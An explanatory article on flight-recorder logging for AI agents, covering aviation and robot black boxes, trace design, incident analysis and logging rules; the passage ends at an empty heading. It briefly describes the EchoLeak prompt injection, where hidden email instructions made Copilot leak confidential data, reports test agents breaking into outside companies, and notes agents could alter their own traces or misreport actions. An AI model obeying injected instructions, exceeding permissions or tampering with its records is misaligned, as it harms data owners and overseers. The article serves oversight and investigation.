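# Flight-recorder logging for AI agents: recording, reconstructing and explaining what an agent did

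## What a flight recorder for AI agents is

A flight recorder for AI agents is software that records each action an agent takes as it happens, so that a person can later work out how the run reached its result. It is named after the recorders on airliners. An AI agent is a language model that other software runs in a loop. The model produces text, and the software carries out any tool calls in it (such as searching a database, editing a file or sending a payment) and returns the results to the model for the next round. In *Transparency in Agentic AI*, Raza, Radwan and colleagues (2026) define these systems by their multiple steps, a state that persists between steps, and contact with outside tools or an environment. They say the risk arises over the whole run, whereas older work on explaining AI looked at single outputs.

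The need for a recorder grew as people stopped watching agents work. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) points out that a person who works alongside an AI assistant serves as its audit trail, because they saw what happened and can remember it. When an agent starts on an automatic alert, finishes in seconds and passes its output to another program, nobody is there to see what it did.

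### The loop and its parts

The harness is the software around the model. It assembles the model's input, runs the tool calls and keeps the agent's memory. The model retains nothing between calls, so the harness must include in each call whatever the model needs from earlier in the run. The context is the exact text and data sent to the model for one call. When a long run outgrows the space available, the harness trims or summarises earlier material, so the context can differ considerably from the full history of the run.

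A step is one operation: a model call, a tool call, a memory edit, a context edit, or a message to another agent. The recorder captures steps without deciding what the agent does. A trace is the ordered set of recorded steps from one run. Traces get long. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) estimates that one task from SWE-bench, a set of software-repair problems, may take dozens of file reads, shell commands and model calls. It also estimates that an agent processing a loan application might make hundreds of calls across several sub-agents.

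Most services that call a language model already log their requests. A typical entry has the time, the address, the number of tokens (the word fragments by which suppliers bill), the response time and the error code. That is enough to find out why the service is slow or expensive. Commercial monitoring platforms such as LangSmith and Langfuse also show every tool call and model interaction, so more data alone does not turn a request log into a record meant for reconstruction.

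The difference between them is mostly in the links between recorded events. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) describes SymTrace, a tool that records runs of several cooperating agents. Its hooks copy each model request with its reply, and each tool call with its result, while the request goes on to its normal destination. The copied values alone don't show how these interactions depend on one another, so SymTrace works that out in a separate stage. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey, similarly distinguishes logging individual operations from correlating them as parts of one workflow.

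A second difference is where the record comes from. *NovaFabric* (2026), the design document for a self-described black-box recorder for agents, opens with the questions that follow an incident: what the agent did, whether the record can be trusted, whether the run can be inspected or reproduced later, and what changed and what that affected. To answer the first, it calls for recording what crossed the network, rather than what a software framework logged. A framework's developers decide in advance which events to log, and they may not have anticipated the incident.

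### What the recorders on aircraft do

Large commercial aircraft in the United States carry two recorders, according to *Cockpit Voice Recorders (CVR) and Flight Data Recorders (FDR)* from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates air accidents there. The voice recorder captures speech and other sounds on the flight deck. The data recorder captures measurements, at least 88 of them on newly built aircraft. The required list, in the online federal regulation *Digital flight data recorders for transport category airplanes* (eCFR), includes time, altitude, airspeed, heading, brake pedals and computer failure. The data recorder must run from the start of the takeoff roll to the end of the landing roll. The airline must keep the data from the last 25 hours of operation, along with the documents needed to convert the raw values into engineering units.

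A flight recorder takes no part in flying the aircraft. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2021), it must draw power from the most reliable supply that can run it "without jeopardizing service to essential or emergency loads". It must also be able to survive a crash that destroys the aircraft. The NTSB's specifications call for it to withstand an impact of 3,400 g, half an hour at 1,100 °C and submersion to 20,000 feet.

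After an accident, the NTSB takes both recorders to its headquarters, extracts the data itself, and uses it as one tool among many. International rules protect this arrangement. Under the International Civil Aviation Organization's annex on accident investigation, the sole objective is prevention, not apportioning blame, and the investigating authority must be independent of anyone who could interfere (quoted in Desjardin, 2020, *ICAO provisions on the protection of accident/incident investigation records*).

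Aircraft recorders can still lose evidence. Cookson (2025) recounts that after an Alaska Airlines accident, nobody pulled the voice recorder's circuit breaker as soon as the plane landed, so the device kept recording on its loop and overwrote the relevant audio.

### The ethical black box

Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka applied the idea to robots in *The case for an ethical black box* (2017). They proposed that, for accountability, robots and autonomous systems should continuously record sensor data and relevant internal status. Without such a record, they argued, investigators could hardly discover why and how a robot had caused an accident, and the public was unlikely to trust the machines.

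*Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) describes a fictional case in which a care robot fails to call for help when an elderly woman collapses, and her family depends on the manufacturer's goodwill to learn what went wrong. Its questions come from transport and healthcare: what happened, why, and what has to change so that it does not happen again. A recorder can answer these only in part, and according to an article from the same research programme, published by bidt, a Bavarian institute for digital research, safety also depends on the social process of investigation. The programme rehearsed that process in *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024), in which volunteers acted out an accident and other volunteers interviewed the witnesses and read their testimony alongside the logged data.

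The most concrete version is the draft standard that Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022), in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*, put out for comment. It has three kinds of record. One "meta data" record identifies the robot, its maker and a responsible person. One "data data" record keeps count of what the box holds and from which dates. The rest are "robot data" records, which hold the operational history, and when the storage is full the newest overwrites the oldest. The fields available for robot data include:

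- the position each motor was told to take, and the position it took
- battery level, and touch, infrared, motion and temperature sensors
- sound clips and camera frames
- text commands to the robot and its text replies
- a code for the robot's decision, with an optional reason

Each record also includes the date, the time and a checksum. Apart from these and the robot's own clock time, every robot data field is optional, so a box could comply with the draft and hold almost nothing useful. Winfield acknowledged in Robohub's *A draft open standard for an Ethical Black Box* (2022) that the draft was incomplete and covered only the data and its format.

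A good entry lets an investigator check an agent's stated reason for a decision against its sensor readings. In the draft's sample record, a small wheeled robot decides to turn left to avoid something on its right and logs the reason "obstacle detected". The same record shows that six of its eight infrared sensors read 0.05, while sensors 6 and 7 read 0.23 and 0.15. To check the reason against these readings, the investigator needs to know where the sensors are on the robot.

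Data flows only from the robot to the box. Winfield wrote in Robohub's *Back to Robot Coding part 2* (2021) that the box "cannot and must not interfere" with the robot's operation. The 2022 draft suggests that a robot could use the box to answer a user who asks "Why did you just do that?", but acknowledges in a footnote that a robot reading its own box would break this principle of passivity.

### A run as a chain of attributable transformations

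The robot standard has two optional fields for text. In a language-model agent nearly everything of interest is text, so the unit of recording has to change from a reading at a given moment to a step. A useful way to write one down is

output = f(input, context)

where f names the component that did the work and its version. A step recorded in this form is an attributable transformation. For a model call, the input is the newest item, such as a user's message or a tool result, and the context is the whole text sent, with that item in it. For other steps the second slot has to stretch a little, to cover whatever the component read besides its input: a database row, a file, a setting.

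Take an invented run in which a shop's agent handles a refund request.

| Step | f | Input | Context, or state read | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Model call | model, May release | customer's message | instructions and message | request to look up order 4417 |
| 2. Tool call | orders service 1.8 | order number | orders database | order history, with the line "refunded 3 March" |
| 3. Context edit | summariser 0.9 | order history | length limit | summary without that line |
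| 4. Model call | model, May release | summary | instructions, message, summary | request to refund $80 |
| 5. Tool call | payments service 3.1 | order number, $80 | customer's account | payment sent |

The customer gets the money twice. A log of model and tool calls would contain every row except the third, and each of those rows looks healthy. Somebody with the full text of steps 2 and 4 could notice that a line had gone missing, but would have to guess what removed it. The complete trace puts the loss at version 0.9 of the summariser. (It does not prove that the model would have refused the refund had the line survived. That takes an experiment.)

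Each step t of a run can be written as oₜ = fₜ(iₜ, cₜ), where the component fₜ takes an input iₜ and a context cₜ and produces an output oₜ. The input and context come either from the outputs of earlier steps or from outside the run, from a user, a web page or a database. An investigator can therefore start at a bad output and work backwards, checking at each step whether the fault was already in the input or context.

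The equation records what happened on one occasion and is not a rule for what would happen on the next. A mathematical function always gives the same output for the same arguments, but a language model may not. *Chronicle* (2026), which presents a tool for turning failed runs into tests, notes that model output is not exactly reproducible even at temperature zero, the setting meant to remove randomness from the choice of words. NovaFabric's design document also warns that suppliers change a model's weights and routing without notice, so a version label such as "May release" may cover more than one f.

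### Where the analogy gives way

An aircraft obeys known physics, which helps investigators interpret the recorded data. Altitude, airspeed and pitch constrain one another, so a faulty reading tends to stand out, and the NTSB can turn a list of measurements into an animation of the flight. The draft robot standard suggests logging motors and nearby sensors every two seconds, which is tolerable because a small robot does not get far in that time. An agent's trace has no comparable constraints for filling gaps. If the recorder misses a tool result, investigators can't infer it from physical laws. A regulator's fixed list of 88 parameters would also be insufficient, since the decisive item may be one sentence in a web page that the agent read forty steps earlier.

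Agents also behave differently from run to run. Chronicle attributes this to the model, to tools that read outside state that has since changed, and to retries and routing that alter how many times a step runs. Rerunning the agent with the same request is therefore a poor way to find out what it did in an earlier run.

A flight data recorder sits in the tail, out of reach of anything the autopilot controls, but an agent with a command line may be running on the machine that stores its trace and could read or even alter the record. Reading alone is enough to undermine the comparison with a flight recorder because, as the robot standard's footnote explains, the recorder influences the run once the trace enters the agent's context.

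An agent recorder can make it possible to replay a failure exactly, which a flight data recorder cannot do. A flight data recorder samples a physical process, whereas an agent's model and tool calls pass through digital interfaces where software can copy them exactly. A harness can then play the copies back. Chronicle did this with only six recorded failures, but each run came out identical in 20 repetitions with no new model calls.

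### Explaining a run and explaining a model call

Someone who asks why the shop's agent paid twice may want to know which information reached the model during the run, what was lost on the way, and which component dropped it. Or they may be asking only about step 4, and why the network, given that context, requested a refund instead of more information. Raza and colleagues divide the methods in the same way. They call logs, provenance (the history of where data came from) and replay operational mechanisms. They call work on the inside of the model mechanistic. This includes probing, which tests what information the network's internal values hold, and circuit analysis, which traces the parts of the network that carry out a computation.

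A flight recorder is an operational method. It treats each model call as a single function f and records what goes in and what comes out, though some recorders could store internal values as well. Rombaut, Masoumzadeh and colleagues (2024) say in *Watson* that this kind of monitoring can show where and when a failure occurred but gives little insight into why the model responded as it did. Their tool tries to fill this gap with a surrogate agent that runs on the same language model with the same settings. The surrogate writes out reasoning that could have led to the recorded output, and the tool then checks whether that reasoning relies on the parts of the prompt that mattered. The result is a possible explanation, which may not match how the model actually produced the output. Asking the agent to explain itself as it works is simpler, but it changes the model's input and so may change the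 behaviour that the investigator wanted to observe.

In early work on robots, *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) expected the ethical black box to store the internal states of a robot's "ethical governor", the component that does its ethical reasoning, so that an investigator could discover exactly why the robot had decided wrongly. That is reasonable when engineers have written the rules in a form that people can read, but a language model has no such component to log. The recorder can instead capture reasoning that the agent explicitly exposes while it runs, as the log-analysis survey specifies. In the equation, that text is another output of f. It may or may not accurately describe the computation behind the decision, and an investigator cannot tell from the trace alone.

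## Deciding what the record must be able to answer

A team has to choose what to record before anything goes wrong, because it cannot recover unrecorded values afterwards. It helps to start from the questions people will ask after an incident. Six questions cover most of what customers, managers and investigators want to know. The table lists the minimum evidence needed to answer each one and what tends to be missing.

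| Question | Least evidence | What tends to be missing |
|---|---|---|
| What happened? | Every step in order, with its result, and confirmation from outside systems of what changed | Retries, failed calls, and effects that took hold despite an error message |
| Which component did it? | The identity and exact version of each component that produced or altered data | Context edits, and model updates behind an unchanged name |
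| What information did it have? | The exact context of the call in question | Text that the harness trimmed, and web pages as they stood at the time |
| Under whose authority? | The person who made the request, the agent's credentials, the permissions in force at that moment, and any approval | The person behind a shared account, and what an approver saw on the screen |
| Why? | All of the above, plus any reasoning the model put into words | The computation inside the model |
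| Would another input have changed the result? | Enough to run the step again, including settings and the state of the tools | Tool state before the call, and model versions that the supplier has withdrawn |

Answering even the first question requires more than a list of tool calls. Suppose the payments service sends a refund and then times out. The trace shows an error even though the customer has the money. Only a transaction number from the service, or a later check of the account, would reveal the mismatch.

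Authority involves both power and permission. In the refund case, the payments service accepted the agent's credentials, so the agent had the power to send $80. Investigators would also want to know whether anyone at the shop had given agents permission to send that much without asking, and whether that permission was in force on the day of the refund.

Investigators asking why the model acted as it did can use the exact context to rule out explanations, though it does not show how the model reached its output. For example, the model at step 4 cannot have used the line "refunded 3 March", because that line was not in its context. A good record also contains what investigators need to answer the last question by experiment. They can restore the missing line, run the call many times and count how often the model still requests the refund.

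### Sorting the causes

Investigators still have to turn these answers into causes that somebody can fix. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, offer a way to do it. They borrow from fields such as aviation, where investigators treat an accident as the end of a chain that runs from an organisation's practices down to one person's mistake. They sort the causes of agent incidents into three groups:

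- System factors stay the same wherever the agent works. They include training data and feedback, learning methods, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and the scaffolding, which is their word for the harness.
- Contextual factors belong to the particular deployment or task: how clear the task was, which tools the agent had, and what information it could reach. For example, a support agent may give generic advice because a rate limit stopped it from fetching the customer's order history.
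- Cognitive errors are visible flaws in what the agent did. It may fail to notice something, misunderstand it, choose badly or carry out a good choice badly. The term makes no claim that the agent has a human-like mind.

A single incident usually has causes in more than one group, and causes in different groups need different fixes. If an agent follows instructions on a malicious web page and sends private data to a stranger, the developer can improve input filtering, and the deployer can block the site.

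Ezell and colleagues then match each group to the evidence that would expose it.

| Group | Activity logs | System documentation | Tool information |
|---|---|---|---|
| System factors | System prompt, logs of harness components | Documentation, change logs, code and other artifacts | |
| Contextual factors | User's prompts, outside information | | Version, permitted actions, instructions, access requirements, state, errors |
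| Cognitive errors | Reasoning, responses and actions | | |

The model's written reasoning, its responses and actions, and details such as timestamps are relevant to all three groups. Exact settings and access to the model are mainly useful for reconstructing the incident.

The refund case shows a weakness in this matching. The exact context of step 4 shows that the summariser had already removed the line about the earlier refund, so the cause belongs with the system factors. Without that context, the agent would seem to have failed to notice the refund, which would be a cognitive error. Ezell and colleagues count outside information as evidence for contextual factors only, but it also matters for cognitive errors, because nobody can say that an agent overlooked something without first establishing that it was in the agent's context. The bottom row of the table also relies heavily on the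 model's written reasoning, which, as they acknowledge, does not always match the reasoning that produced the output.

Their worked example is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers found and Microsoft then fixed. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made Copilot reveal confidential data without any action by the user. From public information, Ezell and colleagues could tell that the harness had missed both the malicious input and the harmful output. They could not tell whether the model had treated the hidden text as a request from the user, or had identified it as an intruder's command and followed it anyway. To find out, investigators would need the email as the agent received it, the intermediate prompts, the outputs, the written reasoning, and the change logs for Microsoft's defences. Public incident databases seldom provide this evidence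 because they rely on news stories and voluntary submissions.

Not all of this evidence belongs in an incident report. Ezell and colleagues would have a report include redacted logs, the exact model and system version, settings such as temperature, and a description of the tools. The company would keep the rest in case investigators asked for it:

- complete inputs and outputs for the model and for every other component
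- a change log for each new version
- the state of each tool before, during and after the agent used it, such as the contents of a shopping basket
- how the agent got access to the tool: through the user's credentials, the developer's, or an account it created itself

Some of this information never appears in an activity log. For example, if a browser agent's log consists of snapshots, it may not show that the user or the agent accepted a data-collection policy in an earlier session.

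### What laws and draft standards ask for

The European Union's AI Act sets logging requirements for systems it classes as high-risk. These include AI that screens job applicants or assesses people's credit, but probably not a shop's refund agent. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically over their lifetime. The events must be relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, to the provider's monitoring once the system is on the market, and to monitoring by the organisation that uses it. The article does not mention prompts, contexts or tool calls. It sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition at a distance, where the log must include the period of each use and who verified the result.

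Article 19 requires the provider to retain the logs it controls, and Article 26 requires the same of the organisation using the system. Both must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose and is at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise.

These duties were to start on 2 August 2026 for most high-risk systems, but an amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone uses such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers.

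The Act gives companies little guidance on which fields to log. Sharif (2026) proposes a set in *Agent Audit Trail*, a common log format for AI agents. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. The draft is dated 29 March 2026, has an expiry date of 29 September 2026, and carries the standard notice that such drafts should be cited only as work in progress. Its guide to the AI Act needs particular care because it uses the old starting date, misattributes the six-month minimum to Article 12, and treats the list for biometric systems as if it applied to every high-risk system.

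Another proposal covers what happens after an incident. In August 2026, participants in the Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition of more than 100 companies and other organisations, published a draft for a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). The draft came after AI agents under test had broken into outside companies, including Hugging Face. Members would report incidents and near misses confidentially. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) compares the scheme to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects voluntary reports so that the whole industry can learn from them.

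According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), members would preserve prompts, traces, tool calls, identities, permissions and credentials. That comes much closer to answering the six questions than the AI Act does, and it includes the evidence on authority that ordinary logs tend to lack. Members would have four business days to make a first confidential report, 30 days to publish preliminary facts where appropriate, and 90 days to give an update on repairs. Cybersecurity Dive also reports a limit of 72 hours for telling customers about a credible exposure of their data. A company that needs a week to pull its logs out of five systems would miss both the four-business-day and 72-hour deadlines.

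The draft also includes the rule that "Intent does not determine whether an event is reportable," which simplifies the recorder's job. If an agent enters another company's system after mistaking it for a simulation, the operator must still report the event. The operator therefore has to establish quickly what the agent did and whether it had permission, but can investigate why later.

SAFE is still far from a working institution. Axios notes that SAFE gives members no legal protection for what they disclose, and a company may hesitate to preserve, let alone share, evidence that could be used against it in court. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had carried out the break-ins, did not belong to the Open Secure AI Alliance in August 2026. In September the alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* still listed SAFE as a request for comments.

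### Personal data, retention and stakes

A complete trace contains a lot of personal information, since the context of a single call may include a customer's address, a doctor's letter or a colleague's email. Ezell and colleagues nonetheless recommend that developers store complete inputs and outputs by default, alongside anonymised user identifiers. Sharif's draft forbids raw inputs and outputs in the audit record and replaces them with hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from the data. Anyone with a copy of the data can check it against the hash, but nobody can turn the hash back into the data.

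In the draft's own example, an agent screens a £500 payment against sanctions lists, approves it and sends it, leaving six records. The records show that the agent approved the transfer with a confidence of 0.97 after considering two alternatives. They contain only hashes of its reasoning and of the details sent to the payment service. The amount appears because the approval record lists it as a cost. The payee does not appear at all, so if the money went to the wrong person, an investigator could not tell from these records who got it.

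Sharif does allow for a second store with the raw data, under tighter access controls and linked to the audit record by a record number. This is sensible for most agents, because it lets people check that logging works without being able to read customers' letters. But the draft leaves the second store optional, and without it nobody can tell what information the agent had. Hashing also doesn't remove all personal data from the first store. Someone who suspects that a hash stands for an order number can hash every possible order number and look for a match. The draft therefore tells companies to look for personal data even in hashed form.

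European data protection law also lets people demand that a company erase their data. Under Sharif's draft, the company would have 30 days to replace the affected record with a placeholder that gives the record's number and time, the type of action and the reason for deletion. An investigator who finds the placeholder knows that a tool call took place and that someone removed its contents lawfully. If the record were simply missing, the gap would look the same as a gap left by a crash or a cover-up. The company would also have to delete the raw copy in the second store, or it would still hold the data.

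How long to keep a trace should depend on how long a fault can go unnoticed. An accountant may find the shop's double refund only at the end of the year. Ezell and colleagues report that in May 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years where it had detected a breach of its usage policies. Approved customers of Anthropic and OpenAI could arrange for the companies to store nothing except what the law required. A shop that relied on its supplier's copy would have nothing left by the time the accountant found the error. Sharif recommends keeping traces for 12 months for high-risk systems and six months for the rest.

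Hashed records need much less storage than full text. Sharif estimates that an agent writing 10,000 hashed records a day would fill 3.6 to 7.2 gigabytes in a year. If half of those records were model calls, each with 400 kilobytes of context, the full text would take up 2 gigabytes a day before compression. Successive contexts in a run repeat most of their text, so storing each passage only once can save much of that space.

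Few companies will want to keep everything about every agent for a year. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping records longer where incidents are more likely or more serious, depending on the agent's task (such as helping with financial decisions), its tools (such as accounts that can make purchases) and the material it reads (such as anything related to weapons). A company might therefore keep full contexts for a month if an agent only searches a public catalogue, but keep the refund agent's until the year's accounts have closed.

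People assign the tier in advance and may get it wrong. The catalogue agent becomes riskier when somebody gives it a payment tool, so such a change in permissions should automatically move it to a higher tier. Operators also need a way to suspend deletion as soon as they suspect an incident, even before they know which runs it involves.

### Testing the record with a planted fault

A team can test whether its record answers the six questions by putting them to people who have only the record. The ethical black box researchers have tried something similar with robots. *What could possibly go wrong?* (Winkle, Jirotka and colleagues, 2020) proposed experiments to learn what a robot's recorder must contain for an accident investigation, and UWE Bristol's *Robots. What could possibly go wrong?* set out plans for three staged accidents. In July 2022 the researchers' project, RoboTIPS, announced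 that it had staged one in Bristol. Five volunteers acted out an accident with a care robot, played by a Pepper robot running a fixed programme, and two investigators investigated it.

RoboTIPS described the investigation as "successfully staged", which describes how the rehearsal went and leaves open whether the investigators found the right cause. The witness interviews in the project's exoskeleton exercise were realistic, but because the investigators could also draw on them, even a correct answer would not show how much the recorder had contributed.

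A drill for an agent's recorder should therefore leave the witnesses out. With the refund agent it could go as follows:

1. Someone outside the investigating team plants a fault in a test copy of the system, such as a summariser that drops any line containing the word "refunded". This person writes an answer key listing the steps that lead from the fault to the harm.
2. The agent handles ordinary requests until it pays somebody twice.
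3. Investigators who know nothing about the fault receive the customer's complaint and the record.
4. They answer the six questions, with "cannot tell" as a permitted answer.
5. The person who planted the fault marks the answers against the key.

A wrong answer should cost more than "cannot tell". The second tells the team which evidence to add, while the first sends engineers to repair a component that works. The clock should run from the complaint to the last answer, and include the time spent getting hold of the logs. For missed steps, let S be the set of steps in the key and F the set that the investigators name:

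share missed = |S \ F| / |S|

S \ F is the set of steps in the key that the investigators did not name. If the key lists steps 3, 4 and 5, and the investigators blame the model and name only 4 and 5, they have missed a third of the chain. They have also missed the step that caused the harm, so the marker should note which steps were missed as well as how many. The marker should separately count false accusations, which are the steps in F but not in S.

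Each drill tests only one kind of fault. A record that helps investigators find a bad summariser may be useless when someone has changed the agent's permissions during a run or a supplier has swapped the model. Some runs should contain no planted fault, to test whether investigators report one anyway. Having a second team work from the ordinary request log instead would show what the recorder adds.

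The answer key needs care on the last two questions. To learn whether the missing line would have changed the result, the person who planted the fault has to restore the line and run step 4 repeatedly. Planting a fault in the summariser does not explain why the model asked for a refund instead of checking further when given the shortened text. The correct answer to that question may be "cannot tell", and investigators who offer a confident explanation should lose marks.

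## Choosing where to record and what to write at each step

If a drill shows that investigators can't tell what text the model was working from, the team has to decide where in the system to put the recorder and what each entry should contain. Another hypothetical refund case illustrates both decisions. In this one, the shop's agent loses track of what the customer complained about.

1. The model reads a ticket from a customer whose new kettle arrived damaged. It asks for the order and the refund policy.
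2. The order lookup returns two items, a kettle at $40 and a laptop at $1,240.
3. A search returns the policy, which promises a full refund for damaged goods.
4. The harness summarises the context to save space. The summary mentions a damaged item but not which item it was.
5. The model chooses a full refund and cites the policy.
6. The payment tool refunds $1,280.

The shop owed the customer $40, so it overpaid by $1,240. The prices and the addition are correct, and the policy is real. The only error was that the word "kettle" went missing, and whether anyone can discover that depends on where the recorder was.

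### Four places to record from

*Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* compares 16 approaches to agent logging on ten yes-or-no criteria, grouped under "where", "what" and "how". "Where" covers whole runs, individual calls to models and tools, and messages between agents or systems. "What" covers five kinds of content: the agents' identity and state, inputs and results, measurements such as time and tokens, reasoning the agent exposes, and permissions. "How" separates recorders built into the agent's own software from those that intercept its traffic at a boundary.

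A recorder inside the harness is a built-in recorder. The harness handles both the long context before step 4 and the short one after it, so a recorder there can log the step as a context edit by a particular version of the summariser. *AgentTrace* (AlSayyad, Huang and Pal, 2026) describes a Python package that works this way. The package wraps the agent's public methods (the functions that other code may call) and writes one entry when a method starts and another when it finishes or fails. It sorts entries into three "surfaces": operational for method calls, cognitive for model calls and any reasoning text, and contextual for databases, web services and files. Each entry has a unique identifier, its surface, the time, and identifiers that link it to the rest of the run.

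This design would have several weaknesses in the refund run. If the developer wrote the summariser as a private function, step 4 would leave no entry. The wrapper also stores summaries of arguments and results, and "order with two items" would describe step 2 accurately without helping an investigator. Recording can also change the run. When the model's reply contains a marked-off reasoning section, AgentTrace logs that section and passes on the answer without it, even if the harness would otherwise have included the reasoning in the next context.

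A gateway is a separate program that the agent's tool calls must pass through. It works even when nobody can alter the agent's code, and it is well placed to record permissions because it can check them. The survey describes a system by Mishra and colleagues whose shared gateway tags each action with authorisation details and the chain of agents that delegated the task. In the refund run, a tool gateway would log steps 2, 3 and 6. An auditor could see that the payment equalled the value of the whole order, but would have no record of the context edit or the model's decision.

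Routing model traffic through a gateway as well would add steps 1 and 5. *NovaFabric* has one proxy for traffic over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools, and another for model calls. The operator installs the second by changing the address to which the agent sends model calls. NovaFabric's design permanently rules out intercepting encrypted traffic, so model calls sent to the original address bypass this proxy.

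*AgentSight* (2025) records from the operating system, an approach that NovaFabric rules out. It uses eBPF, which runs small, pre-checked programs inside the kernel, the core of the operating system. Some probes read the text of model calls at the encryption library, before the text is encrypted. Others monitor programs' requests to the kernel, such as requests to open a file or start another program. This can capture activity that the harness does not record, such as a shell command starting a script that deletes a folder.

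An operating-system recorder can't capture what happens on other machines, such as the payments service's servers. It also lacks the harness's labels. If the summariser calls a model over the network, the probes record the call but don't mark it as a context edit. Somebody has to work out which step each event belongs to, and the survey finds the same problem with gateways.

Built-in recorders can miss some of what an agent does. *FlightRecorder* (Dick, Bliem and colleagues, 2026) describes an extension for the code editor VS Code that records the changes GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, makes to a programmer's files. Eighteen students tried it in hour-long sessions. One group used the agent between minutes 5 and 35, but the recording has a gap because the agent edited files from the command line instead of through the editor's own edit tool. Kernel probes on file writes should have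 caught those edits.

The remaining option is to have the agent report on itself, by instructing the model to write down what it is doing and why. This takes no engineering, and it can bring out a plan or purpose that the model would not otherwise have put into words. After step 5, the report might read "Customer reported damaged goods. Policy allows a full refund. Refunding $1,280." That is consistent with everything in the model's context, and it can't mention the lost word, because the model never had it at step 5. A model can also report actions that never took place. The recorder should therefore store the report as one more model output and get the result of a tool call from the tool. (Whether to believe the reasons in such a report is a matter for a later section.)

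| Capture point | What it captures | What it misses | Cost to the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harness | Context before and after edits, component versions, model and tool calls | Code that nobody instrumented, and programs that the agent starts | Time to write entries; AgentTrace typically writes two per call |
| Gateway | Tool arguments and results, permissions, and model calls if routed through it | Context edits, local files and commands | An extra network stop for each call |
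| Operating system | Files, processes, connections and the text of model calls | Labels for steps, edits in the harness's memory, other machines | "Minimal", according to AgentSight |
| Agent's own report | Stated plans and purposes | Anything outside the context, and anything the model omits or gets wrong | Extra tokens and a changed input |

### Measuring the overhead

The last column is not much use for planning. AlSayyad and colleagues call their overhead low but report no measurement, and *AgentSight* applies the word "minimal" to eBPF as a technology. A team should time its own agent with the recorder on and off:

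overhead = (T_on − T_off) / T_off

T_on and T_off are the times the same work takes with and without the recorder. Since agents vary from run to run, the team should replay recorded model outputs in both conditions so that the agent takes the same path. The team then has to measure the supplier's response time separately.

It makes sense to report recording overhead separately for each type of step, because a single percentage for the whole agent can mislead. If the recorder adds 5 milliseconds to every step, it adds 0.1% to a model call that takes five seconds but doubles the time of a file read that takes 5 milliseconds. An agent that spends its time waiting for a model will hardly slow down, while one that reads thousands of files might slow down noticeably.

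Self-reporting adds tokens that timing measurements alone may not show. If the model writes a 150-token report in each of 100 calls, it writes 15,000 extra tokens. If the reports stay in the context, every later call processes them again, which adds 150 × (1 + 2 + … + 99) = 742,500 input tokens over the run.

The capture points work well together, but most logging approaches in the survey rely on built-in recorders, and only a few combine internal context with outside observation. For the refund agent, a sensible arrangement would be a harness recorder, because of step 4, plus a gateway that keeps its own copy of each payment request and result. Kernel probes become worth adding once the agent can run commands. The harness should attach the run and step identifiers to each outgoing call so that the records can be matched, which the next section covers.

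### What goes into an entry

Most of the logging approaches in the survey record inputs, outputs and measurements, but fewer record reasoning or permissions. According to the survey, for example, AgentTrace records reasoning but not permissions. A recorder can copy inputs and outputs straight from the running program, but someone has to deliberately expose the reasoning or attach the permission to the action.

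An entry detailed enough for the six questions in the previous section needs these fields:

- an identifier for the run, and one for the parent that started it
- the component that did the work, and its version
- the model that the harness requested, and the model that the supplier reported using
- the context as sent, word for word
- sampling settings, such as temperature
- the tool's arguments and its full result
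- the permission that covered the action
- the start and end times, and the outcome

The record has two model fields because developers often request a model by a general name and let the supplier choose the release. In an example from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that sets common formats for monitoring data, a request for "gpt-4" gets a response from "gpt-4-0613". If the record contains only the requested name, an investigator can't tell whether the model changed between two runs.

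Here are the entries for steps 4 and 5. The summariser in this example calls its own small model, so step 4 needs the model fields too. To save space, the table only describes the contexts, but real entries would contain or point to their full text.

| Field | Step 4: context edit | Step 5: model call |
|---|---|---|
| Run and parent | Run 208; parent run 200, which sorts tickets | Run 208; parent run 200, which sorts tickets |
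| Component and version | Summariser 2.3 in harness 5.1 | Main model, called by harness 5.1 |
| Model requested | small-latest | main-latest |
| Model reported | small-0914 | main-0903 |
| Context as sent | Instruction to summarise, ticket, order and policy (6,200 tokens) | Shop's instructions, tool definitions and the summary from step 4 (1,900 tokens) |
| Sampling settings | Temperature 0, limit of 100 tokens | Temperature 0.2, limit of 1,000 tokens |
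| Output | "Customer reports item arrived damaged. Order 5520: kettle $40, laptop $1,240. Policy: full refund for damaged goods." | "Policy gives a full refund for damaged goods." Request to use the payment tool |
| Tool arguments | None | Order 5520, $1,280 |
| Tool result | None | None yet; step 6 has it |
| Permission | Harness may summarise above 6,000 tokens | Agent may refund up to $1,500 without approval |
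| Time | 10:14:07.2 to 10:14:08.9 | 10:14:09.0 to 10:14:12.4 |
| Outcome | Completed; summary replaced ticket, order and policy | Completed; model stopped to request a tool |

An investigator who compares the context of step 4 with its output will find that "kettle arrived damaged" became "item arrived damaged". The entry for step 5 shows that the model wasn't told which item was damaged. It could have asked, and the record doesn't show why it didn't. The permission field shows that the payment was within the agent's limit, so nobody at the shop had to review it.

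Some outcomes change after the step ends. Dick and colleagues capture each Copilot edit as soon as the agent applies it, before the programmer has reviewed it. If the programmer later rejects the edit, researchers have to infer the rejection from later copies of the file. Similarly, a bank can return a payment days after it was made. The recorder should add a new entry for the later event and leave the original outcome unchanged.

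### Why a full transcript is not enough

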